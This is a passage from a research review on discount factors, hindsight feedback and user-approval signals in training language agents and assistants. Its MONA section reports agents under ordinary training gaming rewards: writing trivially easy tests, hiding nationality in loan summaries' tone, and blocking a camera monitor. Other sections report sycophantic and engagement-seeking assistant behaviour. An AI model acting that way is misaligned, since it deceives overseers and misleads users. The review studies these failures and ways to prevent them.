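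*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called RegretBench. A conversation earns 1 if the assistant identifies what the user meant and 0 otherwise, minus penalties for the length of the assistant's messages and for unhelpful behaviour, such as asking another question when the answer is already clear. Regret is the reward lost relative to a reference strategy. It is normalised so that 0 means matching the reference strategy and 1 means doing no better than answering immediately.

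| Model | Identified what the user meant | Average number of questions | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |

The two models understood users about equally often, but Llama 4 Scout's extra questions and longer messages cancelled out almost all the benefit of asking. A measure that counted only the final outcome would have missed this. The ranking depends on how heavily the benchmark penalizes the assistant's words, and Ta and colleagues note that extra confirmation may be worth more when the stakes are high. Their users were simulated too. When these users were less cooperative and gave vague replies, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked almost twice as many questions and its reward fell from 0.57 to 0.43.

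RegretBench has only tested finished models, so its results do not show whether immediate or later feedback caused their behaviour.

### Scoring an agent's steps after the run

The same judge can score an agent's actions either before or after seeing what followed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* using JEV, a commercial model that answers questions with a score between 0 and 1. They added its scores to the usual reward for completing a task and trained a small language model in two text-based environments, the household game ALFWorld and the shopping site WebShop. The table shows how often the trained agents succeeded.

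| What JEV saw | What JEV was asked | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No JEV scores | – | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| The run up to the action | Did the action help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| The whole run | Did the action help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |
| The run up to the action | Will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| The whole run | Will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |

Showing JEV the whole run improved training when JEV judged whether each action had helped. When it judged whether the task would succeed, showing it the whole run made the ALFWorld agent worse than one trained without JEV, probably because every action in a run gets nearly the same score once the ending is visible. On recorded runs, actions that achieved part of the goal averaged 0.63 when JEV judged whether the task would succeed, and actions that did nothing averaged 0.58. When it judged whether the action had helped, the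 averages were 0.66 and 0.30.

Liu and colleagues also report how the scores changed, which is closer to evidence about a reward model than most of these experiments provide. In one task, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. Given only the run so far, JEV scored putting the cold mug in the cabinet at 0.79 and opening the microwave at 0.20. Given the whole run, it scored them at 0.60 and 0.76.

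In the first pair of scores, an easy step towards part of the goal seems to draw JEV away from the step that has to come first. A test of discounting could mistake this for impatience, but a cold mug in the cabinet doesn't complete the task, so even an impatient judge who understood this would have no reason to favour it. JEV could also identify the right steps when the easier one was absent. When it chose the actions itself, it gave the steps towards heating, cleaning or cooling an object only 15% of its probability, but 78% once the researchers removed the easier placement step from the goal.

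These runs lasted at most 30 actions. The other training experiments covered one purchase or a few turns of conversation, so none of them shows what would happen if judges waited months. *ReLiveGym* (2026) comes closer by replaying weeks of real events and telling agents how their earlier commitments turned out. Its main method stores this feedback in a written memory that the agent consults, which changes its later decisions without retraining the policy or a reward model. Training on real outcomes is harder because, as Anderson and colleagues noted, they are rare and arrive late. For example, an examination three months later gives one result for a student who may have had hundreds of conversations with the assistant, and the developer would still have to work out which replies made a difference.

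## Discount factors set by hand when language agents are trained

Even with a reliable score for a whole run, the training algorithm has to divide the credit among the run's steps, and the discount factor γ affects that division. Engineers choose γ because labels on single responses can't reveal it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, report that almost all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values. In a task that never ends, a γ below 1 keeps the total reward finite, but a language model's run always ends, so it doesn't need discounting for that purpose.

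The experiments on γ below concern the training algorithm and the policy it produces. Their main rewards come from programs that check the result, so they provide no evidence of how reward models score delayed benefits.

### What γ counts

γ applies once per step, and engineers also decide what a step is. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, a collection of training environments for language agents, distinguish three options: a single token, a whole response, or the agent's whole interaction with its environment. GRPO, the common algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task, usually takes the third option. The run then has only one step, which amounts to fixing γ at 1.

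The same γ has very different effects under the other two options. If each response has 500 tokens, a γ of 0.99 per response leaves a reward 20 responses ahead with 82% of its weight. A γ of 0.99 per token leaves it with almost none, and γ would have to be about 0.99998 per token to match the first case. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained agents to shop online and solve box-pushing puzzles. This difference in discounting may help explain why their training was stable with a γ of 0.99 when each step was a turn, but γ had to stay at 1 when each step was a token.

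Because γ is applied per step, however long the step takes, it discounts 20 turns taken in five minutes far more heavily than one email followed by a week's wait for the reply. The training run ends when the conversation does, so the student's examination isn't a step and can influence training only through the score.

### Credit for earlier turns

Suppose a run has T turns and earns a reward R only at the end. The algorithm credits each turn with the discounted sum of the rewards from that turn onwards. All of them are zero except the last, so turn t gets

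credit = γ^(T−t) × R.

At γ = 0.95, a turn 20 steps before the end gets 36% of R, and the first turn of a 50-turn run gets 8%. An early decision gets less credit than the final message, even if it determined the outcome.

Discounting also favours short runs over long ones with the same result. Adding a turn in the middle of a run reduces the credit of every earlier turn by 5%, whether or not the new turn is useful. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "length tax".

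A per-turn discount factor γ below 1 can make training favour a less reliable agent. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time if it finishes in 10 turns, and 80% of the time if it spends four more turns checking its work. With γ = 1, training favours checking. With γ = 0.95, the expected credit at the first turn is 0.70 × 0.95^9 = 0.44 without checking and 0.80 × 0.95^13 = 0.41 with it, so training favours skipping the check. Training favours checking only if γ is above about 0.967.

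### Tasks where extra steps are wasted

In one GEM environment, the agent guesses a hidden number between 1 and 50 and learns after each guess whether the number is higher or lower. If the agent is rewarded only for finding the number, then with γ = 1 it gets as much credit for trying 1, 2, 3 and so on as for halving the range each time, provided that both methods finish within the turn limit. Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on this task with different values of γ. Lower values brought the number of guesses down towards about 5.6, the figure they give for binary search. Developers who use GRPO can't adjust γ in this way, and some tune the maximum number of turns instead.

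A similar method can shorten a model's written reasoning. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average response fell from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91.1%. A Llama 3 model's average response fell from 125 tokens to 109, with accuracy almost unchanged at 81%.

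The explanation is that a γ very close to 1 acts mainly as a tie-breaker. If a policy succeeds with probability p and its successful runs have an average length of L, its discounted value is approximately

p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)].

As γ approaches 1, differences in accuracy matter most, and length matters only between policies that are about equally accurate. How close γ has to be depends on the policies being compared. If one policy is 90% accurate with 200 reasoning tokens and another is 88% accurate with 150, the more accurate one has the higher expected discounted reward only when γ is above about 0.9996. In a further test with a smaller Qwen3 model, lower values of γ reliably shortened the responses but could reduce accuracy.

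Ayoub and colleagues selected the γ that gave the shortest responses without lowering accuracy in training. Their main results therefore show that a harmless γ existed for these models and problems, but they had to search for it. They also had to apply γ only to the reasoning. When they discounted the entire response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points because the model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers.

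At least one AI company has discounted an agent's rewards for the same reason. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher*, which describes how the company trained a research agent, gives the credit formula above with a γ below 1. The company discounted the rewards of correct runs to encourage shorter exploration.

### Tasks that need the extra steps

Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, compared four values of γ for a model that solves mathematics problems by writing and running code. Their method, GTPO, gives each turn its own reward. The average scores on two benchmarks were:

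| γ per turn | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45.4% |
| 0.7 | 45.1% |
| 0.9 | 46.9% |
| 1.0 | 46.2% |

Ding and colleagues conclude that γ = 0.9 is the best balance, but the evidence for preferring it to 1 is weak. The scores for γ = 1 on both benchmarks are identical to those of a version that also lacked partial rewards for wrong answers whose code resembled that of correct ones. The advantage of 0.9 may therefore come from the partial rewards. In a comparison without partial rewards, adding the discount lowered the average from 46.2% to 45.3%. The runs also had at most three turns, so even at γ = 0.9 the first turn kept 81% of the final reward.

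Ma and colleagues tested discounting on much longer runs. Their agents worked in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, on requests such as moving a wake-up alarm earlier and turning off the others. A program checks whether each part of the request is complete. ProCredit runs these checks after every turn and rewards any progress made in that turn, in addition to rewarding the agent for finishing the task. The table shows the share of test tasks the agents completed, averaged over three training runs.

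| Model size (parameters) | γ = 0.95 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9 billion | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion | 65.1% | 78.7% |

Removing the discount raised completion by about 3, 10 and 13.5 percentage points. The gain for the smallest model is only slightly larger than the variation between training runs, but the other two are harder to attribute to chance. GiGPO, another training method that Ma and colleagues tested, also did better without discounting with the two larger models.

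The penalty that discounting puts on longer attempts explains much of the difference. Ma and colleagues looked at groups of attempts at a task in which every attempt had succeeded. With γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of the groups. When they recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, the share fell to 5% to 16%. In these results for the 9-billion-parameter model, the agents trained with discounting learned to use fewer turns and failed more often.

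| Task difficulty | Average turns, γ = 0.95 | Average turns, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0 | 16.4 | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| Medium | 18.0 | 21.5 | 64.8% | 78.7% |
| Hard | 24.1 | 31.2 | 9.8% | 19.4% |

The version with γ = 0.95 still included an undiscounted comparison between whole runs, so this was not a pure test of discounting. When every attempt succeeded, that comparison was a tie and the discounted part determined what the agent learned. A γ closer to 1 might also have done less damage. At 0.95, a 31-turn run has to be about 43% more likely to succeed than a 24-turn run to earn the same expected credit at its first turn.

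The number-guessing and AppWorld results are compatible because binary search finds the number in fewer turns without losing accuracy, while an agent working across several apps may need extra turns to look things up or complete another part of the request. An agent trained on both kinds of task with a single γ will waste turns on some tasks or cut others short.

Discounted training can also produce behaviour that looks like neglect of the future. An agent trained with γ = 0.95 may skip a check that would have prevented a failure, even though every reward in its training was for finishing the task at hand. A researcher who saw only the finished agent might attribute this to a time preference in the reward model, when it was caused by the discount factor set in the training code.

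### When the reward model already underweights the future

If the reward at the end of a run is a reward model's score, a later benefit can be discounted twice. The reward model may give the benefit too little weight in the score, and γ then reduces the credit that earlier turns get from the score. Suppose a benefit six months from now would add 10 to the score at full weight, but the reward model gives it a weight of 0.4, so it adds only 4. If γ is 0.95, a turn 20 steps before the end gets 0.95^20 × 4, or about 1.4, in credit for the benefit.

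γ reduces the credit for immediate benefits by the same factor, so it doesn't change the choice between two runs of equal length. But far-sighted work often takes longer. In the earlier example of the billing program, suppose the quick patch takes 10 turns and the lasting fix takes 20. Getting the program working is worth 5 in both cases, and the fix also prevents a failure in six months, which is worth another 6. The table gives the credit at the first turn.

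| Weight on the later benefit | γ | Quick patch | Lasting fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Neither form of discounting alone is enough to make the patch win, but the two together are. A developer who tested them separately could conclude that both were harmless.

Another problem with discounting a reward model's score is that the score's zero point is arbitrary. Subtracting 10 from every score would turn the 5 and 7.4 in the second row into −5 and −2.6. With γ = 0.95, the credit at the first turn would then be −3.2 for the patch and −1.0 for the fix, so the fix would get more credit. When scores are negative, discounting favours longer runs because it shrinks later penalties more. A developer who discounts a reward model's scores therefore has to choose a zero point, whereas a program that gives 1 for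 success and 0 for failure already has a natural one.

Setting γ to 1 can't restore what the score left out. In the second row, the later benefit still has a weight of 0.4. If the reward model had ignored that benefit completely, it would contribute nothing at any γ.

### Deliberate short-sightedness

Most developers use γ = 1 so that an agent can learn from distant rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue that this can be dangerous, because an agent may discover a long plan that earns a high reward in a way its developers don't want and can't detect. Their method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), trains the agent to maximise only the reward for its next step, which is equivalent to γ = 0, but that reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer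 expects to work. It gains nothing from setting up a later trick, since the trick's reward never counts towards the earlier step.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, which made the second step easy. MONA's agent earned less reward in training but wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests.
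- A language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the rewritten version. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. The agent with ordinary training learned to hide it in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA's agent did about as well as is possible without using nationality.
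- In a grid world, the agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the run when it saw the box go in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and push in a second box. MONA's agent pushed in one box, as intended.

Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent trained with MONA will not learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise as good. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. They do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when they judged the risks from such strategies to be limited. MONA also does not prevent undesirable behaviour that takes only one step, such as telling users what they want to hear.

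MONA also conflicts with the hindsight feedback described in the previous section, because its approval must not depend on what actually happens. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the approval depended on the result. The agent went back to encoding nationality, a multi-step failure that MONA is designed to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect foresight to be safer than hindsight for future superhuman systems, provided that other methods deal with the one-step problems. But the shopping chatbot's false claims were a one-step problem that hindsight feedback addresses, and judges who relied on foresight rewarded them.

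The approval model's foresight matters more under MONA than a reward model's does in ordinary training. Suppose an agent can spend a turn writing tests. The effort lowers its reward by 1, but the tests prevent a failure later in the same run that would lower it by 2. With γ = 1, ordinary training counts both effects and favours the tests, even if no one approves of them in advance. MONA counts only the effort and the approval. If the approval model gives the later benefit a weight of 0.4, the total is −1 + 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, and the agent learns to skip the tests. If the benefit depends on an examination months after the run, neither method has a later reward to correct the mistake.

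The approval does not have to be perfect. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to it in the grid world, the agent performed the task less reliably, but letting it optimise a few more steps ahead restored good performance without the camera trick. Learning the approval from data may be harder. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original project's released data, that a neural network with ordinary training used the trick in 91.5% of runs, while one trained with MONA and exact approval never used it and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the exact approval with a learned model that predicted whether each action would lead to the intended behaviour or to the trick. The best resulting agent never used the trick, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of runs. It was trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original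 experiments, so the low figure may reflect too little training more than poor predictions by the approval model.

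## Evidence from deployed assistants and the dispute over what to reward

Companies that run assistants can collect approval from millions of users instead of a small group of paid judges. Users know their own situations better than a judge, but they usually press the thumbs-up or heart button during the conversation, before they know how the advice turns out.

### When users press the button

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a social chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained its main reward model on annotators' comparisons. It trained smaller models to predict user actions, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes.

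Users often ignored an early clarifying question and then gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed, so the thumbs-up model learned to favour long answers over questions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users give a thumbs-up to 6% of immediate answers, 1% of clarifying questions and 10% of answers that follow a question. Asking first raises the chance of approval from 6% to at least 10%. But a model that scores one message at a time scores the question at 1% and the immediate answer at 6%, so an assistant trained on its scores would stop asking. This happens because each reaction is attached to a single message, which has the same effect as setting γ = 0 between turns. User impatience isn't the cause, since these users approve more often when the assistant asks first.

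Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases like "have a good night" are common, so the model could learn to reward pleasantries. Nie and colleagues give no figures for either bias. They didn't use the models of user behaviour directly in reinforcement learning, and used two of them only to help select responses for fine-tuning. They measured success by engagement over seven days, which can't show whether users were better off later.

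An earlier Meta study, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), did train an assistant directly on users' reactions. The researchers chose the "Love" reaction partly because it correlated with users coming back. Users whose share of Love reactions on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. People who already like a product may both use it more and send more Love reactions, so the correlation does not show that replies that earn these reactions bring people back.

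Only about 0.1% of messages received a Love reaction (a heart). Han and colleagues raised that share to 10% in a dataset of a million examples and trained a small Llama model to predict the reaction from the reply and up to ten turns of conversation. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the model's average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of Love reactions. They then trained three versions of a larger Llama model, varying the weight on this prediction while keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed, and tested them on real users.

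| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about three extra Love reactions per 10,000 messages. The assistant became more cheerful, and both versions trained for Love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Because users often send a Love reaction as they leave, the assistant also learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly while the user was still writing to it. The length of its replies barely changed, so training on users' reactions does not always produce a preference for long answers.

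This is good evidence that a reward model trained on immediate approval can change how a deployed assistant behaves. It is weaker evidence of neglect of the future, because the questions that disappeared included offers such as "How can I help you further?", which may have little later benefit.

### Approval and regret

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that had "disempowerment potential", meaning they could leave a user with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that do not fit the user's own values. The most common severe form appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations they analysed. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average.

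The pattern changed when there were signs that the harm had already happened. Approval was well below average in conversations where users seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted the assistant's moral judgements, often with signs of regret. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then wrote that they "regretted it instantly". But users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, and most of them expressed continued belief rather than regret. A later rating therefore helps only if the user has noticed the harm. These comparisons are also between different conversations, so they do not show individual users changing their minds.

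*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* follows the same users over time. Its browser extension, BITE, prompts users to rate a chatbot conversation afterward and again when a related email arrives, such as a booking confirmation. In a two-week trial, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Trust fell in 32 of the conversations and rose in 8. The fall was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but trust was one of five dimensions tested. If the tests were independent and nothing had changed, at least one result this strong would appear about 21% of the time.

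The participants' reasons are more informative than the averages. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. Another raised a rating after checking an answer against research papers. Both had learned something new, so their revisions are evidence of poor foresight rather than impatience. Hindsight bias may also have affected the later ratings, and an email is only a rough sign that someone acted on the advice.

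BITE has not yet been used to train a model, and collecting enough ratings to do so would be slow. At the trial's rate of about nine paired ratings per person, matching the 33,000 prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model would take about 3,700 people two weeks. Even then, each pair would contain one person's two ratings of the same response, whereas a preference label compares two responses.

### Ratings and outcomes over several weeks

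Longer trials assign people to different assistants and follow them for weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) steered a Llama model to be more or less eager to form a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A judge who rated engagement after one conversation would therefore have overestimated the later gap by a factor of more than two.

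Helpfulness ratings, by contrast, hardly differed between the two groups, and the comparison stayed stable through the month. The question a developer asks may therefore affect how misleading an early label is. At least for this trait, asking which reply is more engaging seems riskier than asking which is more helpful.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some talked to an assistant instructed to affirm their views, and others to a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Users of the affirming assistant consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than users of the neutral one did, but were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with other people.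 In a separate experiment, 54.6% of 500 participants chose the affirming assistant after trying all three, so letting users choose would not by itself remove the conflict between helpfulness ratings and social satisfaction.

Other studies found no such conflict. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), early approval and later benefit both favored the chatbot. People who had used it were more willing to recommend it on the day than people who had only filled in a survey, with average scores of 7.9 and 5.8 out of 10. A week later, 56% of respondents from the chatbot group reported an insight from the session, compared with 23% from the survey group.

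Regret and reliance do not always increase either. *Tailored to you* (2026) found no significant difference in regret between users of personalised and ordinary chatbots. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the chatbot group said they had continued their daily task for at least a while, compared with 62% of the word-game group.

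None of these trials measured learning, the outcome that matters most for the student with the assignment.

### The argument about alignment myopia

Denton and colleagues at Google argue that immediate feedback captures the benefits of AI but misses many of its harms. A user notices relief, reassurance or a finished task at once, and can reward it. The loss of a skill or a growing dependence develops over many conversations, so no single reply looks bad enough to mark down. Training therefore reinforces whatever produces the visible benefits. The researchers also argue that replacing human labels with written principles does not solve this problem if the principles are still applied to one output at a time.

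One cited example is a year-long study of cancer specialists, whose productivity rose at first while their expertise gradually eroded. That loss is serious, but an assistant could cause it without a short-sighted reward model, because any tool that reliably does part of a job gives people less practice at it.

Anderson and colleagues make a narrower proposal, which is to keep immediate preferences as the target for work such as coding and summarising, and add an opt-in mode trained for long-term well-being. Their clearest example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable reply on any one evening, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. Labelling each reply separately would not penalise that delay.

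Several ways have been suggested to reward assistants for their long-term effects on users. The easiest is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. Another is to train a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will eventually turn out. The hardest is to wait and compare whole conversations by their results, such as how much regret users later felt. Only this last method doesn't rely on a forecast. The other two first need some outcome data to show that their forecasts are right.

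### Whether reward models cause the harm

Most of the evidence of harm has little bearing on reward models. Kirk and colleagues produced the relationship-seeking behaviour by steering, and Ibrahim and colleagues produced the affirming behaviour with written instructions. Their trials show how such assistants affect users, regardless of what caused the behaviour. Han and colleagues traced a change in behaviour to a reward model, but they did not measure whether users were worse off weeks later.

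Some of the evidence of harm is also weaker than it looks. Denton and colleagues cite a four-week trial by Cathy Fang and co-authors to support the claim that chatbots can contribute to withdrawal and loneliness. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), the trial's updated report found no significant effects of the type of chatbot or conversation participants were assigned. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

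Sharma and colleagues tested directly whether a reward model favours disempowering replies, such as deciding a moral question for the user. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into such replies and sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then picked the reply that the reward model scored highest from increasingly large sets of these samples. The share of disempowering replies among those picked stayed roughly level as the sets grew, whereas it should have risen if the reward model favoured them.

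This reward model therefore did not show the bias found in users' thumbs-up ratings, but it did not correct for it either. It had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, which may explain why it differed from a model trained on raw user reactions. The test's prompts were artificial, and the language model that classified the replies was inconsistent, which could hide a small effect. The test also measured disempowerment, which is not the same as neglect of later outcomes.

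A decisive experiment would train two assistants from the same starting model, one on labels collected immediately and the other on labels collected weeks later, and randomly assign real users to them. The shopping experiment in *RLHS* had a similar structure, but it used simulated outcomes in training and hypothetical purchases in the test.

### Problems with rewarding later outcomes

Later outcomes are noisy. Ibrahim and colleagues found a difference in social satisfaction of 0.2 standard deviations, which takes about 390 people per group to detect with 80% power. Participants had about ten conversations, so if every conversation contributed equally, one would have an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, which would take about 39,000 people per group to detect. A reward model has to score individual replies, whose effects are smaller still. Han and colleagues also warn that very long-term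 signals, such as whether users come back, can be much harder to model than hearts.

More data reduces noise, but it doesn't correct for bias in who answers, since people who are pleased or angry about the result may be more likely to reply to a follow-up survey. Follow-ups also require companies to track what users did after sensitive conversations. Anderson and colleagues accept these difficulties and propose voluntary, minimal follow-ups. They point out that engagement targets already shape users' lives without anyone checking the results.

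Rewarding long-term outcomes can also encourage harmful behaviour. Denton and colleagues describe how recommender systems moved from counting clicks to rewarding long-term retention, which can favour addictive products, and the same could happen with chatbots. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the relationship-seeking assistant lost most of its lead in engagingness over the month, yet it increased participants' distress at parting from it and their intention to seek AI companionship in future. It brought no measurable benefit to their psychological or social health. A reward for return visits would favour that assistant, and would look patient because it counted visits made weeks later.

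Rewarding later satisfaction has a similar weakness, because an assistant can raise satisfaction by improving the outcome or by changing how the user sees it. The Claude users who kept their false beliefs would probably have given good ratings a month later too. A longer reward period also gives an assistant more opportunity to influence the person who will give the reward.

Even an honest assistant can be paternalistic. A student who asks for a finished answer and gets a lesson may be better prepared in three months and still have good reason to be annoyed. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose when they want coaching, require the assistant to briefly justify any pushback, and let users overrule that pushback. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. Denton and colleagues also reject a single fixed idea of long-term welfare, but leave open how to weigh a user's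 present wishes against their long-term welfare.

### Whose patience should count

Calling a reward model too impatient requires a standard for the correct discount rate. That standard could be the user's own rate at the moment of asking, the rate the user would endorse on reflection, or one that discounts later outcomes only for uncertainty.

These standards can rank the two responses to the assignment differently. As before, the finished answer is worth 4 tonight, and the lesson is worth 1 tonight and 5 in the examination. Suppose two students each have an 80% chance of remembering the method. One has a strong present bias (β = 0.6) but otherwise gives the examination a weight of 0.95. The other has no present bias and consistently gives anything three months away a weight of 0.7. The table shows the lesson's value and which response scores higher.

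| Standard | Student with present bias | Consistently impatient student |
|---|---|---|
| User's own rate tonight | 3.3, finished answer | 3.8, finished answer |
| User's rate on reflection | 4.8, lesson | 3.8, finished answer |
| No discount beyond uncertainty | 5.0, lesson | 5.0, lesson |

If the user's own discount rate is the standard, the reward model needs information about the user. A single score for everyone would give delayed benefits too much weight for some people and too little for others. A model trained on hearts learns mostly from the few people who send them. Hearts, like other labels, also don't distinguish impatience from a lack of foresight. Letting users choose between a concierge and a coach would be a crude but more honest way to find out.

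Using the discount rate that users endorse on reflection means collecting their judgements when they are not tempted. For example, a student could say at the start of term how much help they want on the night before a deadline. Asking after the examination is less neutral than it seems, because by then the free evening is long past and the student knows the mark. Hindsight labels could therefore give too much weight to later outcomes, just as immediate labels can give too little. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* deliberately leaves open which of a user's two ratings is correct.

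The standard that discounts later benefits only for uncertainty is the easiest to test, because once a prompt guarantees a later benefit and fixes its size, changing the date should not change the gap between the two scores. It also depends most on good forecasts, since an overconfident reward model would push people to make sacrifices for benefits that never arrive. Applying it also means overruling the consistently impatient student, who has made no mistake about the facts and would say the same next week.

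For decisions that affect only the user, the discount rate the user would endorse on reflection seems the best default. It corrects a lapse that the student with present bias would want corrected, and leaves the other student's settled preference alone. All three standards count a bad forecast as an error, so developers can improve labellers' forecasts without first deciding whose discount rate is right. None of the standards uses the labeller's own rate.

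The case is different when the later burden falls on someone else. A manager who asks an agent for a quick patch to the billing program may have left by the time it fails, and colleagues may lose a weekend repairing it. People can reasonably choose to give their own future less weight, but the manager's impatience is no reason for a reward model to give less weight to the burden on those colleagues.
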